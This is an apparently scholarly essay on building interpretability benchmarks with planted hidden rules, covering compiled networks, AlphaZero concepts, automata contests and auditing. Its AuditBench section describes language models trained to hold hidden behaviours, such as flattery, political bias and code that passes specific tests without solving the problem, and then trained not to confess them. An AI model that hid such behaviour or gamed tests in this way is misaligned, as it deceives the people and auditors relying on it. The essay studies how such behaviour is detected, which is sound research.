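Designers can catch most of these failures before any analyst sees the network. If the number of possible inputs is small, the first step is to run the network on all of them. Ten yes-or-no fields give only 1,024 inputs, so this takes seconds and produces an exact list of the rows where the network and the rule differ. The designers can then look for a pattern in the errors. In the example where the network copies field A, all 32 errors have "yes" in fields B to F, which shows that the network missed one part of the rule.

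*Pando*'s cars have trillions of possible descriptions, so designers of such tests have to check the network on a sample of inputs that it did not see in training. It is best to sample each branch of the rule separately. In 2,000 random inputs, only about 62 would fall under an exception that covers one input in 32, and if the network got all of them wrong, the overall score would hide it.

The wording should also be new, because a network can learn to apply a rule only to phrases it saw in training. Zhong and colleagues tested their networks with a single wording, which the analysts' questions also used. They first searched the training templates to confirm that this wording was not among them, but they looked only for exact matches and could have missed a near copy. A test with one new wording is also weak evidence about other wordings, which would matter if analysts could phrase their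 own questions.

The next step is to test the model from before training on the same questions, since a language model may already favor cheap cars. If it agreed with the rule 80 percent of the time before training, a score of 95 percent afterward is weaker evidence that it learned the rule than it appears. It is also useful to run the interpretability tools on the earlier model. If a tool points to a car's condition there, it can't be detecting something that training added.

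Wang and colleagues argue that designers should also compare the trained network with the original model to check for damage. On a test of conversation, *Pando*'s released car networks scored 85.7 percent of the original Gemma 2's level. A judge could also often tell their reasoning on math problems from the original's. Networks trained only to answer "yes" or "no" could return nothing when asked for a reason, so the analyst loses one black-box method.

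To see whether this damage affects the test, Wang and colleagues trained a second network on each of 80 car rules using DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The second networks recovered much of the lost ability. The logit lens improved most at helping analysts recover the rule where general abilities improved most, and measured changes in those abilities accounted for about a quarter of the variation in its improvement. Both networks in each pair had the same rule, so differences in the rules' difficulty cannot explain this link. Designers can also reduce damage after training by scaling down the change that training made to the weights, as long as the network still follows the rule.

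Designers need an accuracy threshold for accepting a network, and the error it allows should be smaller than the share of inputs in the rule's smallest branch. The 95 percent that Zhong and colleagues required fits their rules well. A four-field tree has sixteen leaves, each covering about 6 percent of inputs, so a network that gets one whole leaf wrong scores about 94 percent and will usually fail. With five fields, a leaf covers only about 3 percent, so a network could get one wrong and still pass.

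### Scoring against the rule or against the network

A network that passes this check may still differ from the rule on some inputs. If it agrees with a 1,024-row rule on 97 percent of rows, it differs on about 31. The designers must then decide whether to grade an analyst's answers against the rule or against the network's outputs.

In the field A example, one analyst might report that the network copies field A, and another might report the full planted rule, including the reversal. The first analyst has described the network fully and correctly, but scoring against the rule would give the higher mark to the second, who cannot have learned about the reversal from a network that does not contain it. Designers should normally score against the network, because interpretability methods are supposed to reveal what is in it. Zhong and colleagues do this when they mark predictions. The TAYSIR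 contest did too, so an entry could win on a network that had failed to learn its grammar.

When the exceptions are scattered, an analyst who recovers the rule exactly will still get about 3% of predictions wrong if they are scored against the network. Specifying which 31 of the 1,024 rows are exceptions would take about 197 bits, while picking a three-field rule out of its family takes 14.7. A complete description of such a network would therefore consist mostly of its mistakes, and few designers want to test whether analysts can list them.

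The designers can avoid the conflict by asking only about the 993 or so rows where the rule and the network agree, so that both ways of scoring give the same result. They can then use the exceptions for a separate, harder test. Knowing the generator does not help an analyst there, because the generator did not produce the exceptions. If the designers keep all the rows in one test, they should report how well the planted rule predicts the network. An analyst who scores above that figure has probably found something the designers did not plant.

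### Compiling the rule into the weights

Designers can set the weights themselves instead of training the network. For a rule that depends on three yes-or-no fields, coded as +1 and −1, they can use one hidden unit for each of the eight combinations. Each unit adds the three fields, reversing the sign of any field that is "no" in its combination, then subtracts 2 and outputs the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The sum before the subtraction is 3 when all three fields match and at most 1 when they do not, so exactly one unit outputs 1 and the rest output 0. The network answers "yes" if that unit's combination is labeled "yes".

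This network follows the rule on all 1,024 rows, and the designers know both what it does and how it works. But it is far too easy to interpret, because an analyst could find the three relevant fields at a glance by seeing that the other seven have weights of zero.

For longer computations, the best-known compiler is Tracr, which turns programs in the RASP language into transformer weights. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) reports that most weights and activations in Tracr's networks are zero, and that no unit has to represent several concepts at once, whereas units in trained networks often seem to. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) adds that the weights are readable because of how Tracr builds them, not because of training. A tool that works on such a network may depend on these properties.

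Compiling works even for rules that training cannot find. For example, people can construct transformers that compute parity, although transformers have trouble learning it (*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, 2026). Writing the programs used to take a lot of work. When Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) built *TracrBench*, a set of 121 compiled programs, GPT-4-turbo wrote only 57 of 101 test programs correctly.

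AI agents can now set a network's weights directly instead of training it. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write transformers this way for 13 tasks, including sorting and multiplication. Each of the 26 runs produced a network that got all 2,000 new test examples right, and the smallest fully accurate networks had a median of 166 weights.

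Even networks written this way need checking, because they may be accurate only on the tested inputs. One of them finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger, up to 1,000 times. That limit is just enough for three-digit numbers, since 999 and 1 need all 1,000 steps. With the same limit, a version that accepted larger numbers would stop too early on 5,000 and 1. Mehta and colleagues warn that a perfect test score does not guarantee correct answers on every input.

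*InterpBench* tries to combine a known mechanism with more natural weights. Gupta and colleagues start from a program, assign each of its steps to a part of a new transformer, and train the transformer. During training, they run it on one input, replace the activations of one part with those from a second input, and reward it for giving the answer that the program gives after the same swap. A transformer can give all the right answers even if parts with no assigned step also influence its output, so the researchers also swap the activations of those parts and penalize any change in the answer. They trained the 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on the validation inputs.

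The weights of these networks look much more like those of normally trained ones, and knowing the true mechanism made it easier to rank methods. ACDC, a method that searches for the parts of a network responsible for a behavior, clearly beat one of its rivals, while an earlier comparison on other networks had been much less clear. But each network performs only one task, so it has too few concepts for several to share the same units, and the guarantee covers only that task's inputs. The training also forces each network to follow a program step by step, so *InterpBench* cannot show how well a method would work on a network like Casper's transformer, which learned to label its inputs without following the program.

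## Judging whether results carry over to structured knowledge

Even if designers confirm that a network trained on a randomly drawn rule follows it on every input, a critic can still doubt that the test has much to do with microscope AI, which aims to extract structured knowledge. A randomly drawn rule may have no short description, so a method could fail the test because there was nothing short to find, and then succeed on a model that had learned something about proteins or chess.

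### Most random tables have no short description

For full lookup tables, a counting argument makes the objection exact. A yes-or-no rule on ten yes-or-no fields is a table of 1,024 rows, and there are 2^1,024 such tables. In any given language, such as English or a programming language, each description of a table can be written as a string of bits. There is one string of length 0, two of length 1, four of length 2 and so on, so there are 2^1,014 − 1 strings shorter than 1,014 bits. Each string describes at most one table, so fewer than one table in 1,024 has a description shorter than 1,014 bits. Copying out the whole table takes only 1,024 bits.

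A cleverer language does not help, because there are only enough very short descriptions for a few of the tables. Similarly, an analyst with a rich stock of concepts can describe some tables more briefly only by taking longer to describe others.

An approximate description does not help much either. Any description fixes a prediction for every row, and the chance that a random table agrees with one fixed prediction on at least 70 percent of the rows is less than one in 10^35. There are only about 2.5 × 10^30 descriptions of up to 100 bits, so hardly any random table has one that gets 70 percent of the rows right, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. A table that follows a rule on three of the ten fields can be described exactly in about 15 bits. Even a perfect analyst who studies a network trained on a full random table can therefore report only the table or some of its rows.

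The objection is weaker for rules that use only a few fields. A four-field tree from *Pando* takes a few dozen bits to describe, plus its exact cut-offs, and it covers trillions of possible cars. But the generator labels the leaves at random, so knowing the answer for one kind of car barely helps predict the answer for another. The rule is also unrelated to anything else the network has learned. A scientific law is usually short too, but it also fits with other things scientists know.

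### Why memorized facts resisted explanation

Language models memorize facts, so they contain something close to a natural lookup table. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Fact Finding*, a series of posts about how the small language model Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They traced the recall of 1,500 athletes' sports to five layers with about 50,000 neurons. They could not explain how those neurons recalled the sports, and in the fourth post they argued that nobody should have expected an explanation.

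The argument depends on which features the network can use to recall an athlete's sport. The feature "is LeBron James" determines the sport but applies to one person, while "first name is George" applies to many people but doesn't determine their sport. If a feature applied to many people and determined their sport, the network could use it to work out the sport of athletes it had never encountered, and the task would no longer be pure memorization. So when a network only memorizes, no step between the name and the answer corresponds to a useful general concept.

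Each neuron still has an exact description, but it is a lookup table of the neuron's output for each athlete, which might be 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. The network's answer is the sum of thousands of these tables. An analyst who wrote them all down would know no more than one who ran the network on each athlete.

The argument rules out only explanations that break a computation into meaningful steps. The lookup could still have some overall organization. For instance, each neuron might contribute weak, independent evidence for a sport. The team considered ideas like this but found no efficient way to search through them, because whenever they refuted one there was a similar one to try. They also suggested studying which training examples led to the network's answers instead of how it computes them.

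The trouble seems to come more from memorized facts than from neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, and used them to trace how language models compute their answers. A method that works through neurons might therefore fail on a network that had memorized random facts but do well on one that had learned something general.

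Most real knowledge combines rules with memorization. In the DeepMind team's example, adding "s" forms most English plurals, but a speaker has to memorize "children". Even the team's facts about which sport an athlete plays were not pure memorization, since the last part of a name gives a slight hint about the sport. Test designers can imitate this mixture by planting a short rule with a list of random exceptions and scoring the two separately. They should expect a good method to recover the rule and miss most of the exceptions.

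### Concepts that hold in new chess positions

The best-known attempt at microscope AI looked for knowledge of the opposite kind. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, wanted chess ideas that AlphaZero had and people lacked. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another, and their procedure had five steps:

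1. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. Any idea behind the difference probably came late in training.
2. For each position, they recorded the network's activations along the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and along worse lines.
3. They searched for a direction in the activations, a list of weights that are mostly zero, that scored the preferred line above the worse ones at every step.
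4. They tested whether the direction was teachable. They found other positions where the same direction separated good play from bad, trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on some of them, and checked whether it chose better moves on the rest.
5. They kept a direction only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reproduce it better than activations from human games.

The teaching step removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the novelty step removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 percent.

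Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles that used the same concepts. Together they matched AlphaZero on 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and on 24 of 51 afterward. The biggest individual gain was from 0 to 5 out of 12, and the smallest was from 6 out of 16 to 7 out of 15. Of the 13 concepts, the grandmasters improved on eight, stayed level on three, and got worse on two.

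This is modest evidence. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, but a gain of 11 puzzles distributed across the 13 concepts in that way would have a standard error of at least 0.3. The average is still more than twice that. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that some puzzles may have been harder than others, and that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. A second group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions could have tested the second possibility. The experiment with the weaker network did include such a comparison, and the network improved more when trained on a concept's own positions than on random ones.

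For hidden-rule tests, the teaching step is the most useful part, because it checks for structure without an answer key. A student who learns a concept from a few examples does better on new ones, which is impossible with a random table. The first round of puzzles was also much like a prior-only run, since it measured how well the grandmasters did before they saw anything from AlphaZero.

The novelty step addresses the risk that an analyst studying a real model will succeed just by guessing familiar concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, an earlier study, found that researchers could read many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although it was trained without human games. An analyst who probes for ideas from chess books will therefore often succeed, but those ideas may not be the ones that make the network strong. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment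 through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the center with up to 85 percent accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50 to 65 percent accuracy from its deeper layers.

### Automata that resemble software

Automata allow a closer comparison than athletes' names and chess positions, which differ in too many ways to show how much a method's success depends on structure. Two contests set the same task but generated their automata differently. In Abbadingo, entrants recovered randomly connected automata from labeled strings, and state merging did best. Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues, who organized the 2010 StaMinA contest, objected in *A Framework for the Competitive Evaluation of Model Inference Techniques* that such automata are "not at all representative"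 of software.

Abbadingo's strings used only two symbols, and every state was equally likely to lead to a given state. A program responds to many kinds of event, such as mouse clicks and function calls. A few of its states, such as a main menu or an error handler, connect to many others, while most are single steps in a longer sequence.

The organizers examined models of 20 existing systems. Most states had one or two arrows in and one or two out, and each model usually had one or two hubs. The models were also deep. By the organizers' fitted trend, a model with 50 states needs about 19 steps to reach its most remote state, whereas Abbadingo's formula gives about 9.

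The organizers then adapted a generator that other researchers had designed for networks such as the web. It adds one state at a time and draws an arrow to it from a random existing state. It then draws arrows from the new state to some of the existing state's neighbors, to some of their neighbors, and so on until a random stopping point. States that already have many connections tend to gain more, and some become hubs. The organizers adjusted the settings until the automata looked like the 20 real ones, which they admit was largely a matter of judgment.

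The organizers also had to change how they generated strings, because with 50 possible symbols, an automaton of this kind rejects nearly every random string. They produced accepted strings by walking through the automaton at random, and rejected ones by making about three random changes to an accepted string. Their score combines accuracy on accepted strings with accuracy on rejected ones, so that random guessing scores about 50 percent and always giving the same answer scores zero.

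The contest had 100 automata of about 50 states each, five for every combination of five alphabet sizes and four amounts of training data. The organizers ran Price's state-merging method on all of them as a baseline. *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers* describes the winning program, DFASAT, which Heule and Verwer built on the same method. The table gives the average scores with all the training data and with one eighth of it.

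| Symbols in the alphabet | State merging, all data | State merging, one eighth | DFASAT, all data | DFASAT, one eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98% | 66% | 99% | 75% |
| 5 | 97% | 52% | 99% | 59% |
| 10 | 93% | 50% | 99% | 86% |
| 20 | 90% | 50% | 99% | 95% |
| 50 | 81% | 52% | 99% | 95% |

With little data and more than a few symbols, state merging did no better than chance. On the same problems, DFASAT scored 86 percent with 10 symbols and 95 percent with 20 or 50, because it used a different kind of evidence. Price's program merges states whose "accept" and "reject" labels match. DFASAT favors merging states that share the symbols that can come next on the way to an accepted string. It also rules out any merge that would give a new outgoing symbol to a state it has already settled. Once merging has shrunk the problem enough, a solver searches for the smallest automaton that completes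 the partial solution. DFASAT repeats the process with some randomness and takes a vote among about 100 of the resulting automata.

Shared outgoing symbols are good evidence that two states are really one in software, but they are useless in Abbadingo, where there are only two symbols and every state has an arrow for both. If two unrelated states each have two outgoing symbols picked at random from 50, they will have the same pair once in 1,225 times, so a match is a strong sign that two states are the same. With five symbols to pick from, a chance match happens once in ten times, and with two it always happens.

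The contest introduced hubs, larger alphabets and scarcer data together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of structure. State merging still scored 98 percent with two symbols and plenty of data, which suggests its collapse elsewhere was due more to the larger alphabets and scarcer data than to the hubs. Heule and Verwer also point out that random walks often produce the same string twice, especially with few symbols. The problems with large alphabets therefore had more distinct examples, and Heule and Verwer expect this helped DFASAT.

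They also developed DFASAT on the contest's own problems. They found, for example, that it solved more problems if it accepted a string when only 10 percent of the automata voted for it. So the 95 percent shows that a method can exploit structure that a generator copied from 20 systems, and the method could score lower on other software. However, Walkinshaw, Lambeau and colleagues (2012) report in *STAMINA* that many of the entries improved substantially on the earlier state of the art.

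### Whether failure on simple rules sets a lower bound

These results bear on Zhong and colleagues' argument that *Pando* is an easier case than auditing a real model. Its rules are short, every field has a label, and the designers know the right answer. In a real model, the features that matter may be spread out or never appear in the input by name. They argue that methods that struggle on *Pando* are therefore unlikely to succeed on real models, so its negative results set a lower bound on the difficulty of real auditing. They also warn that success on *Pando* does not guarantee success elsewhere.

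The argument assumes that the simple case is easier for every method. That is reasonable if the real case is only a larger version of the simple one, but the real case may also contain something that helps. An automaton with 50 symbols looks harder to recover than one with two, and in StaMinA it was harder for state merging but easier for DFASAT. With one eighth of the data, state merging scored 66 percent on two symbols and 52 percent on 50, while DFASAT scored 75 percent on two and 95 percent on 50. Testing DFASAT only on small alphabets would therefore have underestimated how well it could do on larger ones. The additional distinct examples may explain part of DFASAT's improvement, although state merging still did worse on the larger alphabet.

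Whether the argument holds for a tool in *Pando* therefore depends on what the tool relies on. Gradient attribution and RelP estimate how much each field affects the answer, whether or not the rule makes sense. Their failure on *Pando* would have been a bad sign for harder cases. A sparse autoencoder relies on features that summarize what a model learned from ordinary text. These could help when the hidden behavior involves a concept that has its own feature, such as government regulation. They are less useful when a generator has picked seats and color at random. The autoencoders' failure in *Pando* is therefore weaker evidence about real models than a failure of RelP would have been.

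### Hidden behaviors designed by hand

A benchmark with meaningful hidden behaviors can test this reasoning, at least roughly. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 behaviors. One version flatters every user, one favors Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and one grows increasingly defensive about the dignity of inanimate objects. They instilled each behavior with either documents describing it or conversations demonstrating it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, which made 56 models in all.

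The analyst was an AI agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model being tested, and in most conditions it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten predictions, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them described the hidden behavior. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs. The best tool needed only black-box access. It had a second language model write many opening passages, collected the target's continuations and showed them to the agent, which then succeeded in 58.0 percent of runs. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders, which had failed on *Pando*'s arbitrary rules, also brought little benefit on these meaningful behaviors, whatever the type of model. Their failure on *Pando* was a fair guide in this case, even though the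 argument for treating it as a lower bound has a gap.

The one striking exception was a model that expresses skepticism whenever a conversation turns to specific AI legislation. The agent found this behavior in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and criticism of government. The autoencoder should be more helpful for meaningful behaviors like this one. But the model was one of 12 on which the researchers had developed their tools, and with two of the black-box tools, the agent found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs.

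The same behavior could be easy or hard to find, depending on how the researchers had trained the model to have it. On models that learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that researchers should test tools on models trained in several ways. This also applies to *Pando*, which installed all its rules with the same kind of training.

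Their results also include a failure caused by the analyst agent. One model writes code that passes specific tests without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features about the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Designers who measure only the agent's final success will blame the tool for such failures. Zhong and colleagues reduced this risk by also checking directly whether each tool's scores separated the fields that mattered from the rest.

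The 14 behaviors make a more realistic target than a random tree, but nobody can calculate the chance of guessing them. Flattery, self-promotion and deference to users are among the first faults people would suspect in a chatbot, and the agent had ten guesses. Designers could measure this chance by asking the agent for ten predictions before it talks to the model. The agent named the skepticism about AI laws in only one of 16 runs, even after a long conversation, so it probably would rarely have guessed it without one. It found the concern with animal welfare by chat in 60 of 64 runs, but that success rate doesn't show how much the conversation helped.

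Llama 3.3 had quirks before the researchers trained it, so an agent can also report a real fault that nobody planted and get no credit. Random rules mostly avoid this problem with hand-designed behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues add that narrow training of this kind changes a small part of a model in ways that interpretability tools can often detect. Their models may therefore be easier to audit than one whose faults developed gradually throughout training.

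### Random rules as a control

One reply to the critic is that random rules do not need to resemble knowledge if designers use them as a control. They train one set of networks on meaningful rules and another on random rules with the same number of fields and the same share of "yes" answers. They then measure the prior-only score and how much a tool improves the analyst's score in each set.

If the tool helps equally with random and meaningful rules, it can reveal a rule whether or not the rule makes sense. If it helps only with meaningful rules, the interpretation depends on the prior-only score. When that score is high, the gain may come from the analyst's common sense, prompted by a few suggestive words from the tool. For example, one method seemed to read the countries of PersonaQA's invented people from a network, but it succeeded only when the countries suited their names. When the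 prior-only score is low, the tool is probably using the structure of the rule, as DFASAT did, and testing only on random rules would have understated how useful the tool is. It would be odd for a tool to help only with random rules, but this could happen if the meaningful rules were so easy that analysts did not need it.

A control can also contain nothing to find. For example, the gray tile in the ordinary scene of Yang and colleagues' glass room has no effect on anything.

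### Rules that are structured but unfamiliar

Another reply is that designers can draw rules at random and still give them structure. The guessing bound requires many possible rules, and the counting argument about tables limits how many rules can have short descriptions, but a design can satisfy both. To defeat guessing, the number of possible rules must be much larger than the number of different answers the analyst could receive. For a short description, the number of bits needed to identify the rule must be much smaller than the number of cases it covers. Both conditions can hold because the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible rules.

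Identifying one rule in a family of about a billion equally likely rules takes 30 bits. An analyst with ten yes-or-no answers can therefore name the right rule at most once in a million times, and the rule can still cover trillions of inputs. A smaller family can be too easy. Suppose a generator picks two of ten measurements, one of four ways to combine them (their sum, their product, the larger or the smaller) and one of eight cut-offs. That makes 1,440 rules, and ten answers could be enough to name the right one 71 percent of the time. A white-box tool could then add little, so designers should either enlarge the family or allow fewer answers.

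Rules like these also give an interpretability method something to find inside the network. If the rule depends on the product of two measurements, a network might compute something like that product as an intermediate step. The product would then be a general concept in the DeepMind team's sense, since it applies to every input and determines the output, but no analyst would have thought of it in advance, because the generator chose it. Such a rule is much closer than a random table to what researchers hope to find with microscope AI.

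Worlds with strange physics, such as those that Wiemann and colleagues designed, are another source of unfamiliar structure. *EvoSCM* (2026) uses those worlds and describes a score that measures the share of worlds a model solves in at least one of k attempts. Guessing can raise this score. If a generator could produce 80 equally likely worlds, at least one of ten independent guesses would be right about 12 percent of the time. The ten predictions in AuditBench raise the same problem. Designers who allow several attempts should allow the same number in the prior-only run.

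Findings newer than the analyst's training data have structure that nobody invented for the test. Zhao and colleagues include a scientific relation in their collection of recent laws only if the paper's first preprint and journal publication both came after the tested model's training data ended. One language model extracts the relation and another reviews it, and the researchers can rerun the process for later dates as new models appear. An expert might still predict some of these findings from older work, so designers need to measure the prior-only score here too.

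### Choosing a kind of rule

The table compares the main options for a designer who wants to know whether a method would work on structured knowledge.

| Kind of rule | Risk that analysts guess it | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn evenly from all tables or all functions of a few fields | Lowest, and designers can calculate it | Low, because the outputs follow no pattern |
| Drawn from a small language of building blocks | Low if the family is large, and designers can calculate it | Medium, because a short description covers every case but the designers chose the blocks |
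| Familiar rule in altered form | Medium, because memory misleads analysts about the change but helps with the rest | Medium to high, depending on how natural the change is |
| Finding newer than the analyst's training data | Unknown until measured, and it rises as models train on later data | High |
| Behavior designed by hand, as in AuditBench | Unknown until measured, and often high for common faults | High for audits of chatbots, low for science |

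Rules drawn uniformly at random from all possible rules are best used as a control and as a first test of a new tool. They are easy to produce in large numbers, and success on them cannot come from common sense. Failure on them is not a good reason to reject a tool that relies on meaning or regularity.

The main test of any method for microscope AI should use rules from a small language, because they are the only option in the table with both a known chance of being guessed and a short description worth extracting. Designers have to vary the building blocks, because if every rule compares a sum with a cut-off, analysts will learn to look for sums.

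Altered rules answer a narrower question, which is whether an analyst follows evidence that contradicts common knowledge. They suit tests of language models as analysts, because these models already know so many rules. The change also has to be visible in the data, which Zhao and colleagues confirmed by checking that each formula failed on observations from the other version.

A recent finding makes a good final test of a method before researchers apply it to a real scientific model. They can simulate data from the finding, train a network on the data, and see whether analysts recover the relation. Such findings will always be scarce, and each is useful for only a limited time, so it makes sense to save them for methods that have already passed a larger test on randomly generated rules.

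Hand-designed behaviors are the right choice when the goal is to audit chatbots, because the faults that matter there are ones people can name. They are a poor guide to scientific discovery, where the interesting answer is one nobody had listed. Researchers who use them should test the analyst on every behavior without access to the model, and report results separately for the behaviors the analyst can guess this way and those it cannot.
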